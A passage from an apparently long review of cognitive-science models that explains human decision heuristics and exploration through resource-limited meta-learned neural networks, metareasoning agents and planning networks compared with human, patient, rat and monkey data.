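| Neither | 2 | 27 | 72% | Bounded network, for 22 |
| Neither | 4 | 23 | 57% | Bounded network, for 9 |

In the first two experiments, the researchers left the bounded network out of the comparison for individuals because its predictions overlap with those of the heuristics. The evidence for the heuristics was strong, exceeding 99% probability for 19 of the 23 people who fitted the single-cue strategy and for everyone who fitted equal weighting. These people could see all the attributes for free, a situation in which earlier studies had mostly found that people used weighted sums.

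The bounded network predicted the pooled participants' choices better than the heuristics did. In the ranking experiment, it fitted 12 people better than the single-cue strategy did. These 12 had lower β values than the other participants, which suggests that they used more than one attribute.

The researchers first ran a four-attribute version without side information. Only 14 of its 23 participants did better than chance, so they ran a simpler version with two attributes. At the end of each task in that version, they asked participants which attribute mattered more and whether high values were good. The bounded network matched people's answers about direction far better than an ideal observer did, but it had no clear advantage on importance.

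The hard version also shows how much such counts can depend on the details of the fitting. In his dissertation, Binz assigned 15 of the 23 participants to the bounded network and none to equal weighting. The published analysis of the same data assigned nine to the bounded network and six to equal weighting. The result for known rankings barely changed, from 22 people to 23.

People whose choices were best fitted by a higher β, meaning a shorter algorithm, also answered faster. The rank correlation between β and response time was −0.42 with known rankings and −0.36 with known directions. The correlation printed for the two-attribute experiment is 0.37, which would mean that these people answered more slowly, but it is almost certainly missing a minus sign. The test statistic beside it is −2.54, and the text describes the same link as in the other experiments.

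The penalty is on storage, not time, so this link doesn't follow directly from the theory. Simple strategies may just be quicker to carry out. Carelessness could also produce the link, since careless people answer quickly and partly at random, and a very heavily penalized network comes close to guessing.

### A fairer benchmark

The evidence for heuristics comes largely from comparing them with an ideal observer, which learns the weights by approximate Bayesian inference. But Binz and colleagues did not give this observer the attributes' ranking or directions, and in a footnote they describe it as "slightly less ideal than a true ideal observer". The single-cue model used the ranking, and equal weighting relies on all the attributes pointing the same way. The heuristics may therefore have fitted people's behaviour better partly because they had information that the ideal observer lacked.

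A fully informed ideal observer would at first behave much like a heuristic. If it knows that all the weights are positive, it guesses the same value for each before any feedback (about 0.8 in these tasks), so its first decision uses exactly equal weighting. If it knows the ranking, it expects the top attribute's weight to be about 1.5 in size and the bottom attribute's about 0.3, so it relies most on the top attribute.

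The network trained without the length penalty is a good substitute for such an observer, because it trained on tasks with the side information. In a related test with four attributes, Binz found that networks without the penalty deviated very little from the Bayes-optimal learner. In the simulations, this network also leaned towards heuristics early in each task but moved away from them later, and only the network with the penalty kept using them.

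The most informative test is therefore whether people kept to heuristics late in a task more than the unpenalized network would. The heuristics did predict people's choices better than the ideal observer at every step, including the last ones. But the researchers didn't test the unpenalized network separately. They included it only as the bounded network with β set to 0, so the choices of some of the 22 people who fitted the bounded network in the two-attribute experiment may have fitted it with no penalty.

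In the experiment with known directions, the bounded network also fitted all but four participants better than equal weighting did. The difference came from the first decision of each task. People who know that high values are good can choose well immediately, as can the bounded network, but the equal-weighting model first has to learn from feedback whether its one weight is positive or negative. Starting that model with a positive weight would probably have removed most of the difference.

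Participants improved within tasks but not from one task to the next. Binz and colleagues take this as support for their assumption that meta-learning happened before the experiment, through evolution, experience or both. The result fits their theory, but it also fits other explanations. The instructions already described what the tasks had in common, so participants had little left to learn across tasks. A person who chose a heuristic by thinking about the instructions, without any meta-learning, wouldn't improve across tasks either. And if people learn across tasks nearly as slowly as the network did, 30 tasks are too few to show it.

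Khosravi and colleagues did find improvement across tasks in the airline experiment, where nobody told participants how punctual each airline generally was.

The model doesn't explain how a person switches strategy after reading one sentence of instructions, because it uses a separate network for each environment. Binz and colleagues suggest giving a single network a description of the environment at the start of each task.

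The other gap concerns people who know both the ranking and the directions, like the viewer in the film example. By the earlier arithmetic, fixed weights in a ratio of roughly 11 : 7 : 4 : 2 would capture about 95% of the variation for them before any feedback. The three environments don't show whether the need to save storage would lead a network to lose that advantage, or which heuristic it would use if so.

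### Heuristics as extreme priors

Parpart and colleagues had derived heuristics without penalizing storage or computation. They start with a regression in which the direction of every attribute is known. The prior on each weight is the positive half of a bell curve with width η. A small η makes the prior strong, because it puts most of the probability on weights close to zero.

As η shrinks, the estimated weights shrink too, but this doesn't affect the choice, which depends only on the sign of the weighted sum. What matters is the ratio between the weights. To find it, divide each weight by η and call the result v. The logarithm of the probability of v, given the data, is then

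constant − ½‖v‖² + (η / σ²) v·Xᵀy − (η² / 2σ²) ‖Xv‖²

where y holds the observed outcomes, X the differences between the options on each attribute, and σ the noise. The last two terms contain all the data, and both disappear as η approaches zero. Only the prior is left, and it is the same for every attribute, so every v has an average of √(2/π), or about 0.8. The weights become equal whatever the data show, and the regression turns into equal weighting.

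At the other extreme, a very weak prior gives ordinary regression with fixed signs. Parpart and colleagues tested priors of many strengths on the same 20 real-world problems, ranging from predicting house prices to predicting how long mammals sleep. A prior of intermediate strength gave the best predictions on every problem and with every amount of training data. They conclude that giving information less weight is better than ignoring it, and that heuristics do well because they resemble sensible priors.

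Take-the-best was harder to derive. The lasso, a kind of regression that sets many weights to zero, does not produce it, because with known directions the lasso also turns into equal weighting. Parpart and colleagues instead built a model that makes a separate prediction for each attribute. A strong prior stops the other attributes from influencing that prediction, so each prediction depends only on how reliable its own attribute is.

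In the film example, the cues were right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. On the model's scale, where a useless cue scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1, the rating scores 0.8 and favors film A, while the director (0.6) and the Oscar (0.4) favor film B. The prior alone doesn't determine which heuristic appears, because the choice also depends on how the model combines the cues. It picks A if it follows the highest-scoring cue, as take-the-best does, and B if it counts the cues favoring each film, as equal weighting does.

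Binz and colleagues see this as an advantage of their theory, in which a single objective produces either take-the-best or equal weighting, depending on the environment. They add that theories which build strategies from single computations find take-the-best easily but struggle with equal weighting.

Both accounts can be right about different things. Parpart and colleagues show that an agent with the right prior and unlimited resources has no reason to ignore information. They leave open whether people use heuristics because the better, intermediate models are too hard to compute, or whether people use something like those models and only appear to use heuristics. A regression with known directions and a prior of intermediate strength would be a good model to test against equal weighting in the alien experiment.

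*Robust priors for regularized regression* (2020) turns the heuristics equal weighting and take-the-best into priors for regression. In the prior based on take-the-best, the weights decrease exponentially from the most reliable attribute to the least reliable.

### Later models of the same choices

Researchers still use the hand-written heuristics for comparison. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) describes an automated search for psychological theories and uses take-the-best, equal weighting and weighted adding as its baseline theories of such choices.

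Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, reused the task with known rankings and the Gini measure, but charged for description length differently. They use a default network and an overriding network, as in the model that Sandbrink and Summerfield describe, and maximise

average reward − λ [ L(default) + L(policy | default) ]

Moskovitz and colleagues use two lengths. The first is the storage that the default network needs, which they limit with the same kind of noise that Binz and colleagues use. The second is the KL divergence of the final policy from the default policy. They compare the default network to System 1 and the overriding network to System 2.

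They also simulated the Stroop task, and the default network learned to read the word and ignore the colour of the print. They compared the simulated patterns with published findings and didn't fit the model to individual people's choices, so this is weaker evidence about what any one person did than the alien experiments are.

Jagadish and colleagues modelled 15 experiments with networks trained on tasks written by a language model. The data included the choices of Binz and colleagues' participants. The networks were not penalized for storage, because the aim was to test whether adaptation to realistic tasks is enough to explain behaviour. In the language model's classification problems, as in real data sets, only a few attributes contributed much to the answer. If everyday decisions are similar, a person who relies on one or two attributes may be close to optimal even with unlimited storage.

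Binz and colleagues suggest that putting people under a mental load could help separate the two explanations. If limited resources cause the simple strategies, people should simplify further under the load, even though the tasks stay the same. Adaptation to the tasks doesn't by itself predict any change. Bröder and Schiffer's participants did use take-the-best more under a memory load, but they had to remember the attributes as well as combine them.

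## Exploration under a limit on description length, since 2019

Participants in the alien experiments saw the right answer after every decision, whichever alien they picked. Outside the laboratory, people often see only the result of the option they chose. To find out whether another dish at a restaurant is better, for example, they have to give up one they already like. Researchers call this the explore-exploit dilemma and usually study it with slot machines.

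How much a player should explore depends on how many choices remain. Suppose machine A pays 5 every time. Machine B also pays a fixed amount, but the player doesn't know whether it is 2 or 7, and both are equally likely. With one choice left, the player should take A, because B is worth only 4.5 on average. With two choices left, the player should try B first. That choice earns 4.5 on average, and the next earns 6 on average, because the player can stay with B if it pays 7 and switch to A if it pays 2. The expected total is 10.5, compared with 10 for playing A twice.

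A Bayes-optimal player extends this calculation to every sequence of results that could follow. With two machines that either pay out or don't, ten pulls can lead to 1,001 tallies of wins and losses. With ten machines and 100 pulls, there are about 3 × 10²². If payouts can be any amount, nobody can list the possible results, and exact solutions exist only for a few special cases, such as the endless games that the Gittins index solves.

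### Three simple rules

Researchers have therefore proposed simpler rules, three of which are easy to compare when there are two machines, A and B. V is the estimated average payout of A minus that of B. The standard deviations σ_A and σ_B measure the uncertainty about each machine. R is the difference σ_A − σ_B, and T is the total uncertainty, √(σ_A² + σ_B²). Φ again turns any number into a probability.

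- Random choice weighted by value: P(A) = Φ(w₁V). The player usually picks the machine that looks better, and picks the other more often when the two look similar.
- A bonus for uncertainty: P(A) = Φ(w₁V + w₂R). The player treats a machine as more attractive if its payout is less certain.
- Thompson sampling: P(A) = Φ(V/T). The player compares one random draw per machine, and the difference between the draws has a mean of V and a standard deviation of T.

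The table shows how often each rule would pick A if A's estimated payout is 5, B's is 4, and both weights are 1.

| Uncertainty | Weighted by value | Bonus for uncertainty | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ± 1, B ± 1 | 84% | 84% | 76% |
| A ± 3, B ± 3 | 84% | 84% | 59% |
| A ± 1, B ± 3 | 84% | 16% | 62% |

The bonus leads the player to seek out the less familiar machine, which psychologists call directed exploration. Under Thompson sampling, the player chooses more randomly when unsure about all the machines, which is a form of random exploration. In 2018 the psychologist Samuel Gershman found that people combine the two.

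### Learning to explore under a cap

In *Where Do Heuristics Come From?*, Binz and Endres (2019) asked whether exploration heuristics would emerge in a network that learned how to explore under a penalty on its description length. They trained recurrent networks on games with two slot machines and varied the penalty. Networks with a heavy penalty relied mostly on the estimated payouts, while those with a lighter one behaved more like an unconstrained network. For 42 of the 44 people they analysed from Gershman's study, the evidence strongly favoured the networks over a rule that always chooses the machine with the higher estimate.

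Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning*, developed the idea further by replacing the charge with a cap:

maximise the average of r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H, subject to KL(q, p) ≤ C

Here r₁ to r_H are the rewards from the H pulls in a game. KL(q, p) measures how much storage the network's parameters need, as in the alien study, and C is the most the network may use. The training procedure enforces the cap by adjusting a charge per nat, which rises while the network is over the cap and falls while it is under. Each network trains on 32 million games. (As in the alien study, the numbers rank the networks by length but aren't literal file sizes.)

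Binz and Schulz trained networks with caps from 1 to 10,000 nats and measured how closely each one's choices followed the three rules.

| Cap in nats | How the network explores |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Noisy choice weighted by value |
| 100 to 1,000 | Increasingly like Thompson sampling, with a small extra influence of value |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Still closer to Thompson sampling, with a small bonus for uncertainty |

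A network with little storage can keep a rough average of each machine's payouts. To use uncertainty, it also has to track how much it has learned about each machine and combine that with the averages, which takes a longer algorithm. Longer algorithms earned more reward. The best rule for a given cap on algorithm length also depends on the length of the game, since a player has less reason to explore in a short game.

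### Forty-four people and two machines

Each of the 44 people had played 20 games of ten pulls. Binz and Schulz fitted a cap to each person and compared the capped network with the three simple rules, a hybrid of all three, and a network without a cap. They scored the models with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which measures how badly a model predicts the choices and adds a penalty for each fitted parameter. Lower scores are better, and a model that gave every choice a 50% chance would score about 12,200.

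The capped network scored best, at 5,563, followed by the hybrid at 6,159. It also gave the best fit for 32 of the 44 people. Unlike the alien experiments, this comparison tested the unlimited network separately, and the limit on storage improved the fit to people's choices.

Part of the 596-point gap comes from the penalty for fitted parameters, because the hybrid has three and the capped network has two. If the totals are sums of the individual scores, as the paper's formula suggests, the extra parameter accounts for about 230 points. The result didn't depend on this penalty, since the capped network also won under a criterion that penalizes parameters less.

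The networks' other advantage is harder to dismiss. Binz and Schulz let the networks choose at random on a small share of pulls, to allow for slips, but gave the simple rules and the hybrid no such allowance. If a person accidentally makes a choice that a model gave a probability of 1 in 10,000, the slip adds about 18 points to the model's score. With a 2% allowance for random choices, it adds about 9. Giving every model the same allowance would show how much of the gap remains.

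The standard deviation of each machine's payouts is about 3.2 in the 2019 paper and 1 in the 2022 paper, so the later networks may not have trained on exactly the game that people played.

### Short algorithms and the gambling task

Researchers can't ask a person to use a shorter algorithm, so Binz and Schulz looked for people who might already have fewer computational resources, starting with patients who had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region in the lower middle of the front of the brain.

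In 1994, Antoine Bechara and colleagues gave patients with prefrontal cortex damage the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players draw 100 cards from four decks. In two of the decks, every card pays 100 but losses average 125 a card, so players lose 25 a card on average. In the other two, every card pays 50 but losses average 25, so players gain 25 a card on average. Healthy players gradually learned to prefer the second pair. The patients kept choosing the first, and did worse than if they had picked decks at random.

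To give the networks enough tasks to train on, Binz and Schulz generated decks with random properties. Each deck had a steady gain and irregular losses, and both the gain and the average loss ranged from 0 to 150. On the original task, networks with a high cap mostly chose the good decks, while networks with a sufficiently low cap mostly chose the bad ones, as the patients did.

They attribute this to an agent with few resources concentrating on what is easy to estimate. A player learns a steady gain from one card but needs many cards to estimate the losses. In one of the bad decks, the only loss is one penalty of 1,250 in every ten cards. A network with very little storage learns to track the gains and ignore the losses.

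Looking only at gains works well in training. The largest of four random gains averages 120 and the average loss is 75, so a player using this shortcut earns about 45 a card, compared with 0 for picking at random. In the Iowa task, the decks with larger gains have much larger losses, so the same shortcut loses 25 a card. This explains how the patients could do worse than chance, which random errors alone wouldn't cause.

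Neurologists have other explanations. Fellows (2007), in *Advances in understanding ventromedial prefrontal function*, points out that the bad decks look best at first, so players have to change their minds later. People and animals with damage in this region have trouble abandoning an option that used to be rewarded. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* adds that in one bad deck the large losses come relatively late. Reordering the decks so that the losses come early would help distinguish these explanations. Patients should improve if they have trouble changing their minds, but not if they ignore irregular losses whenever they occur.

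Bechara et al. (2005) reply that many of these patients do very well on a card-sorting test that also requires them to change their minds, and that some understand the gambling task but still play badly. The second finding is also a problem for the storage account, because a patient who knows which decks lose money has already factored in the losses.

Results from another version of the task fit the storage account better. According to *Decision making in frontotemporal dementia*, patients still preferred the bad decks when researchers reversed the task so that losses were immediate and gains were delayed. If the good decks in this version have the larger steady losses, as they would in a mirror image of the original, a player who tracks only the steady part would also prefer the bad decks. Binz and Schulz simulated only the original version.

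The match with the patients is therefore suggestive, but poor play in this task can have many causes. *Differences in Learning and Persistency Characterizing Behavior in Chronic Pain* lists poor learning, poor memory, unusual sensitivity to gains or losses, and inconsistent choices. Standard models of the task have separate parameters for several of these. To favour one explanation, researchers would have to show that it predicts the patients' sequence of choices better than the others do, but Binz and Schulz compared only the overall proportions.

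### Exploration in adolescence

For the third comparison, Binz and Schulz used data that Somerville and colleagues had collected from 147 people aged 12 to 28. The researchers chose the first four pulls in each game, and the player then made either one or six free choices. In some games the player had seen one machine once and the other three times, and picking the less familiar machine counted as directed exploration. In other games the player had seen each machine twice, and picking the one with the lower average reward counted as random exploration.

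A player who explores strategically should explore more with six choices left than with one. Strategic directed exploration increased during adolescence, while strategic random exploration stayed the same. The networks showed the same pattern as their description-length limit rose from 100 to 10,000 nats.

The effect of the cap was about half as large as the effect of age. Binz and Schulz suspected that people expect payouts to be noisier than they were in this experiment, so they retrained the networks with 50% more noise. This increased the effect of the cap, but it was still smaller than the effect of age.

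The retraining also shows that a second adjustment changes the same result. In their commentary *Meta-learned models as tools to test theories of cognitive development*, Nussenbaum and Hartley (2024) distinguish two explanations of why learning changes with age. Children may have less capacity than adults, or they may have adapted to different environments. A researcher can represent the first by changing a network's size or description-length cap, and the second by changing its training tasks. Nussenbaum and Hartley recommend doing both, and expect capacity and experience to interact as people grow up.

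Binz and Endres show that in their 2019 model, multiplying the penalty on storage by ten is mathematically equivalent to assuming a tenth as much training data. A network with a short algorithm can therefore represent a person who has little storage, has seen few similar games, or both, as may well be true of a 13-year-old.

Other studies suggest that exploration changes with age in more than one way. Giron, Ciranka and colleagues (2023), in *Developmental changes in exploration resemble stochastic optimization*, analysed the choices of 281 people aged 5 to 55, who searched a grid where neighbouring squares had similar rewards. How far people generalised from one square to others, how much they valued uncertainty, and how randomly they chose all changed rapidly in childhood and then hardly at all. The model needed all three to describe people's behaviour.

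The finding that random exploration stays constant also depends on how researchers measure random exploration. *Exploration heuristics decrease during youth* counted choices that ignore value separately and found fewer of them in 16- and 17-year-olds than in younger participants. *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism*, which used the same type of game as Somerville and colleagues, attributes older adults' reduced random exploration to the amount of evidence they require before choosing. That amount is different from the length of their algorithm.

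### Charging for each computation instead

The capped networks use the same amount of computation for every pull. In *A resource rational account of the explore-exploit dilemma via metareasoning* (2024), Prakhar Godara and Tilman Diego Alemán instead proposed an agent that can store any policy without penalty but loses a fixed amount of reward, c, for each computation.

The agent chooses between machines that give a reward of 1 or nothing, and it can plan before each pull. Without planning, it assumes it will stay with one machine for the rest of the game, so it picks the one with the higher estimated reward. In each computation, it simulates one pull of a machine, works out what its beliefs would be after a win and after a loss, and revises the value of that choice. It can then pull a machine or compute again. Most earlier metareasoning models did all their computing before the first action,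 but this agent alternates between computing and acting.

For example, suppose A has paid out in three of five pulls, B is untried, and ten pulls remain. Assuming at first that every payout rate is equally likely, the agent estimates A's rate at 4/7 and B's at 1/2. Pulling only A would earn 5.71 on average, and pulling only B would earn 5. The agent then imagines pulling B once. If it won, it would raise its estimate of B to 2/3 and stay with B, and if it lost, it would return to A. This plan earns 6.07 on average, so the agent now prefers to start with B. Ignoring any later computations, imagining the pull is worthwhile if it reduces the agent's earnings by less than about 0.36. With only two pulls left, the same computation wouldn't change the agent's choice.

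Godara and Alemán proved that an agent with the best policy computes only when doing so changes its next choice, because it can postpone any other computation until it needs the result. Although this ruled out many policies, they could find the exact best policy for two machines only in games of up to six pulls. For longer games they allowed one computation before each pull, and the results stayed the same when they relaxed that limit as far as their computing power permitted.

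As the penalty for each computation rises, the agent computes less, and earlier in the game. It also explores uncertain machines less and repeats its choices more. Among pairs of machines with equal payout rates, agents with a low penalty compute most when both machines rarely pay, while those with a high one compute most when both pay often. The paper reports this reversal but doesn't explain it.

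An experimenter could test the model by making it harder for participants to think, for instance with a time limit. Godara and Alemán predict that in longer games, the timing of exploration will change most when both machines rarely pay. The total reward should change most when the machines pay well on average but at clearly different rates.

### Storage costs and running costs

Binz and colleagues borrow a distinction from information theory between the bits needed to implement an algorithm and the space, time or effort needed to execute it. In a network, restricting the weights limits the first, and restricting the activity that passes through them limits the second.

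The agent pays for storage once, however often it uses the algorithm, but pays the running cost every time. Suppose a better way of exploring earns an extra 0.2 points a game. If storing it costs the equivalent of 50 points, it is worthwhile only for someone who plays more than 250 games. If running it costs 0.1 points a game, it is worthwhile from the first game, and if running it costs 0.3, it never is. The two kinds of cost therefore lead to different predictions:

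| What the experimenter changes | If only storage is costly | If only running is costly |
|---|---|---|
| Less time for each choice | No reason to change strategy | Less planning and less directed exploration immediately |
| Payouts ten times as large | The same choices | More planning immediately |
| One game comes up much more often | A better strategy for that game after enough practice | No change in how that game is worth playing |
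| More kinds of game to remember | Simpler strategies, shared between games | No change within each game |

The first prediction has the most direct evidence. Wu, Schulz and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty*, had 99 people play 40 rounds with four machines. They had 400 milliseconds for each choice in some rounds and unlimited time in the others. Under time pressure, they gave uncertain machines a smaller bonus (0.16 instead of 0.26), and their odds of repeating a choice were 1.4 times as high. Without a time limit, they took longer to choose when they were more uncertain.

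How much a person can store doesn't change from one round to the next, so a storage limit alone can't explain these results. People must be saving time or effort while they choose. They may also have a storage limit, which would affect their choices in both kinds of round.

The experiment only partly fits Godara and Alemán's model. Their agent repeats choices under pressure because it stays with the machine that looks best. Wu and colleagues' participants also repeated more of the choices that had paid badly, and expected payouts influenced their choices less overall. They seem to have relied on habit, much as policy compression predicts. Other studies that Wu and colleagues cite even found that people explored more when their mental capacity was under strain.

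How people fall short of the optimum might also help distinguish a limit on description length from a penalty on computation. The networks with the shortest algorithms choose noisily, while the agents with the highest penalty on computation become more repetitive. But this repetition partly follows from Godara and Alemán's assumption that an agent that doesn't plan takes the machine with the higher estimate. If they had assumed that it picks at random, a higher penalty would have made its choices noisier.

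Exploration also depends on how much an agent can remember while it runs. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025), trained agents explored without any bonus for doing so, but only if they could remember enough of their experience and the same environment came up repeatedly. A researcher who saw too little exploration could therefore blame a limit on the algorithm's description length when the cause was limited memory.

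Nussenbaum and Hartley suggest looking for cases where people know a rule but don't use it, which studies have often found in children. A storage limit should affect which rules a child can learn, and a running limit should affect whether the child can apply them. They expect the storage limit to depend more on how the brain's circuits are wired, and the running limit more on how active those circuits are during the task. A researcher could therefore ask children before each choice which machine they know less about. If a child answers correctly but doesn't explore that machine when it would be worthwhile, the child has stored the information but is limited in using it.

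## Networks that learn when and what to simulate, since 2017

The networks that learned to play slot machines and judge aliens did the same amount of calculation for every choice, whether the options were far apart or almost equal. People pause before only some choices. In *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, Chen, Callaway and colleagues (2026) object that several earlier models, including the bounded network of Binz and colleagues, learn strategies but can't put more effort into harder problems. The model of Moskovitz and colleagues can only choose between a simple strategy and a complex one.

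Researchers have tried to close this gap by giving networks an extra action. Instead of moving, the network can run a simulation, take in the result and then decide again whether to move.

### How many steps to imagine

*Metacontrol for Adaptive Imagination-Based Optimization* (Hamrick, Ballard and colleagues, 2017) was an early attempt to build a network that learns when and what to simulate. Its agent has to get a spaceship to its mothership in exactly 11 time steps, firing the thrusters only once. Up to five planets bend the ship's path.

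One network proposes a thrust, and another predicts where the ship would end up. A third network, the manager, decides whether to fire or to run another simulation and improve the proposal, up to ten times. The manager learns by reinforcement to minimise

total loss = error in the ship's final position + τ × number of simulations

where τ is the price of one simulation. The researchers compared it with agents that always ran the same number.

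With five planets, an agent that fired without simulating had an average error of 0.583. Repeated simulation reduced the error to 0.068 with a perfect simulator and to 0.117 with a good learned one. In scenes with one or two planets, agents gained little after two or three simulations, but with four or five planets they needed five to eight. Any fixed number of simulations is therefore too high for some scenes or too low for others.

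The manager learned to run more simulations in harder scenes. Its total loss was typically 11% lower than that of the best fixed number of simulations when it used the learned simulator, and 15% lower when it used the perfect one. Its error was smaller than that of the best fixed number even when the penalty for each simulation was close to zero, perhaps because it could stop as soon as it had a good solution.

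The manager did less well when it had to choose between two simulators. It mostly picked the more reliable one, but only 9% of the versions trained this way beat the best fixed number of simulations. Hamrick and colleagues partly blame a training term that rewarded varied choices, which kept the manager simulating when it should have fired.

### Stopping to think in a maze

In 2024, Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar compared a network with 94 people who played the same maze game online. Unlike the spaceship task, which involves a single decision, the maze allowed both the network and the people to stop and plan at every step.

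The maze was a grid of 16 squares with walls and a hidden goal. Once players found the goal, the game moved them to a random square, and they had to return to the goal as many times as they could before 20 seconds were up. Then a new maze began.

The researchers estimated how long people thought by removing the time it takes to see the screen and press a key. They measured this time in separate mazes that showed the best path, so nobody had to plan. People thought longer when they were far from the goal and before the first move of each return trip.

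At each step, the network could move in one of four directions or run a rollout, an imagined sequence of up to eight moves and their predicted results. A move used 400 milliseconds of the 20 seconds, and a rollout used 120. The researchers added no other penalty, so the only drawback of a rollout was losing the time for three tenths of a move. If a rollout has a one in four chance of revealing a route two moves shorter, it saves half a move on average, which is more than it uses, so it is worth running. A rollout can't save any moves when the network is one step from the goal.

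A rollout changes the network's behaviour in three steps:

1. The network draws an imagined move from its current policy, predicts where that leads, and continues from there until it reaches the place where it believes the goal is or has made eight moves.
2. It receives the imagined moves as input, along with a signal for whether they reached the goal.
3. This input changes its hidden state, so the same weights now produce different probabilities for the next real move.

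The network became more likely to take a rollout's first move if the rollout reached the goal, and less likely if it failed. A rollout contains no new facts about the maze, since the network already receives the walls as input and has found the goal. It gives the network more time to process this information.

After eight million practice episodes, the network used rollouts on about 30% of its steps. It collected fewer rewards when the researchers prevented rollouts, and also when they kept the number of rollouts the same but shuffled their timing. So the network had learned when to run rollouts, as well as how to use the results.

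Smaller networks often ran more rollouts than larger ones, and networks of every size ran more of them early in training. Planning seems to compensate when a network can't yet produce good moves immediately.

To compare the network with people, the researchers made it follow each person's moves and recorded how likely it was to run a rollout at each point.

| Predictor of a person's thinking time | Average correlation |
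|---|---|
| Network's probability of a rollout | 0.186 |
| Distance to the goal | 0.272 |
| Network's probability of a rollout, with distance held fixed | 0.070 |

Distance alone predicted thinking time better than the network did. The last correlation, 0.07, is well above chance, so the network captures something besides distance, but it accounts for only about half a percent of the variation. Much of the rest may be noise that no model could predict. The network's explanation is that people should think longer when they are far away because there is more to gain. But any planner that takes longer to work out longer routes would show the same pattern.

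The network also learned differently from the participants, who played well almost immediately after reading the instructions. The researchers suggest that people may already have a general method of planning and only have to supply the map for a new task.

### Replay in rats

Jensen and colleagues modelled the rollouts on replay, a pattern of activity in the hippocampus, which is a brain region involved in memory and navigation. Many hippocampal cells each fire when an animal is in a particular place. During replay, these cells fire in rapid sequence while a rat is standing still, as if it were running along a path.

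The researchers reanalysed recordings from rats in a maze whose walls changed between sessions. The rats alternated between a home location, which they could learn, and a reward placed at random. Their replays passed through walls less often than expected by chance, and through the home location more often. When a replay reached home without crossing a wall, the rat's next move was more likely to match the first step of the replay. This effect was not significant when the rat was looking for the randomly placed reward.

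When a rat had several replays in a row before heading home, the later ones reached home more often. The third replay did so more often than the first (p = 0.009), but the evidence that the second did was weaker (p = 0.068).

This would happen if each replay improved the rat's plan and the better plan then shaped the next replay. But the rat may already have decided where to go, in which case the replay would only reflect that decision. The researchers could read off the probability of each move before and after a rollout in the network, but not before and after a replay in a rat. Some neuroscientists doubt that replay serves planning at all, and it may have other functions, such as strengthening memories. Experimenters could find out whether replays influence the rats' choices by altering the replays and checking whether the rats' next moves change.

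The recordings are also a poor test of whether rats balance thinking against acting. Unlike the human players, the rats didn't pause longer when they were further from home. But they had to wait 5 to 15 seconds before the next reward was available, so they could have planned during that time without losing anything.

### Choosing what to think about

The maze network decides whether to run a rollout, but every rollout starts from its current square and follows its current policy. Chen and colleagues built a network that also chooses what to simulate. In their example, someone deciding whether to buy popcorn at the cinema could recall how it tasted last time, imagine the queue or compare the price.

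The network has physical actions, such as buying the popcorn, and mental actions, such as recalling its taste. A mental action leaves the world unchanged and sends a query to a separate module, the information generator, which stands for memory or imagination. The answer becomes part of the network's next input. Each mental action also brings a small negative reward, so training maximises

average of [ reward from physical actions − total cost of mental actions ]

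This network has the same objective as the metalevel decision process. In that process, researchers specify in advance what the agent can believe and how each computation changes those beliefs. The network has to learn how to store the information it has gathered, and it uses the same hidden state to choose its next query. It therefore needs no separate controller for its computations, which removes one source of the regress. The researchers still design the information generator by hand, and they do not explain how a brain would acquire the computations themselves.

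They first tested the network on choices between two or three snacks, for which Callaway, Rangel and Griffiths had calculated a nearly optimal way of looking at the options. Each mental action gave the network a noisy sample of one snack's value. Each sample reduced the reward by 0.005 if the network stayed with the same snack and by 0.12 if it switched.

The network learned to favour snacks it had sampled less, as people do. When choosing among three snacks, people at first look at the worst one about as often as expected by chance, then neglect it. The network showed the same pattern.

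Its hidden state also closely matched a Bayesian agent's beliefs. A linear formula could recover the Bayesian estimate for each snack, and the precision of that estimate, almost perfectly from that state. Sampling left then right led to roughly the same state as sampling right then left. Later samples moved the state less than earlier ones, as they would for a Bayesian agent. Given the spread of values and the noise in this task, a Bayesian agent moves its estimate about 28% of the way towards the first sample, 22% towards the second and 18% towards the third.

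### Monkeys choosing pictures

Chen and colleagues then compared the network with recordings from macaques. In a 2016 study by Rich and Wallis, monkeys chose between two pictures that they had learned to associate with different rewards. Before the monkey chose, activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex just above the eyes, alternately represented the values of the two pictures.

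The network's hidden state also alternated. In both the monkeys and the network, switches were more common when the rejected picture was valuable and before a mistake, and less common when the chosen picture was valuable.

Part of this match follows from how the researchers set up the comparison. The network receives evidence about one picture at a time, and they trained their decoder to recognise the value of the picture the network had just sampled, so the decoded value had to alternate whenever the network switched pictures. The variation in the number of switches is better evidence because nobody programmed it, although the researchers chose the sampling costs for this task partly to reproduce the monkeys' rapid switching.

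They also reanalysed a 2023 experiment by McGinty and Lupkin, in which monkeys had to look directly at each option to judge it. The value of the first option appeared in the neural recordings before that of the second. As the second value appeared, the pattern representing the first value shifted, and the second value took on a pattern close to the first's original one. The network showed the same shift. However, the researchers had fixed the order and number of the network's samples for this comparison, so the similarity concerns how a brain or network stores values, not how it chooses what to think about.

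### Planning, with and without backtracking

In the planning task, people had 15 seconds to find and follow a good path through a branching diagram of 11 locations. Each location added or subtracted 1, 2, 4 or 8 points, and people could see this value only while looking at the location. The network could query a location for its points and connections, losing 0.24 points per query, and then had to switch from planning to moving.

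People and the network both tended to look next at a location further along the path with the highest total so far. Suppose one branch starts with 4 points and the other with −2. It makes sense to explore the first branch further. If the next location there is worth −8, that path's total falls to −4, and the other branch looks better.

Both also looked repeatedly at locations near the start, which a planner with perfect memory wouldn't need to do. When the researchers made the network forget more by adding noise to its hidden state, it became more inclined to return to locations that had led to good results.

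People also looked back from a location to the one before it more often than chance would predict, but the network didn't. Chen and colleagues suggest that people were backtracking explicitly and that the network could more often avoid doing so. The network may have retained the earlier part of the path better than a person does after a few seconds of looking around a screen.

The network also updated its plans optimistically. It became more likely to take a step when it found that the step led to a good location, but it did not become less likely to take a step when it found that both continuations were bad, although a correct calculation would have lowered that step's value. This optimism had surprisingly little effect on its behaviour.

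The researchers let the network query a location only after it had queried the one before it, so it had to plan forwards. The model therefore can't explain why people tend to plan forwards, a tendency that wasted clicks in some of the spider webs.

### Stepping through a sequence in the brain

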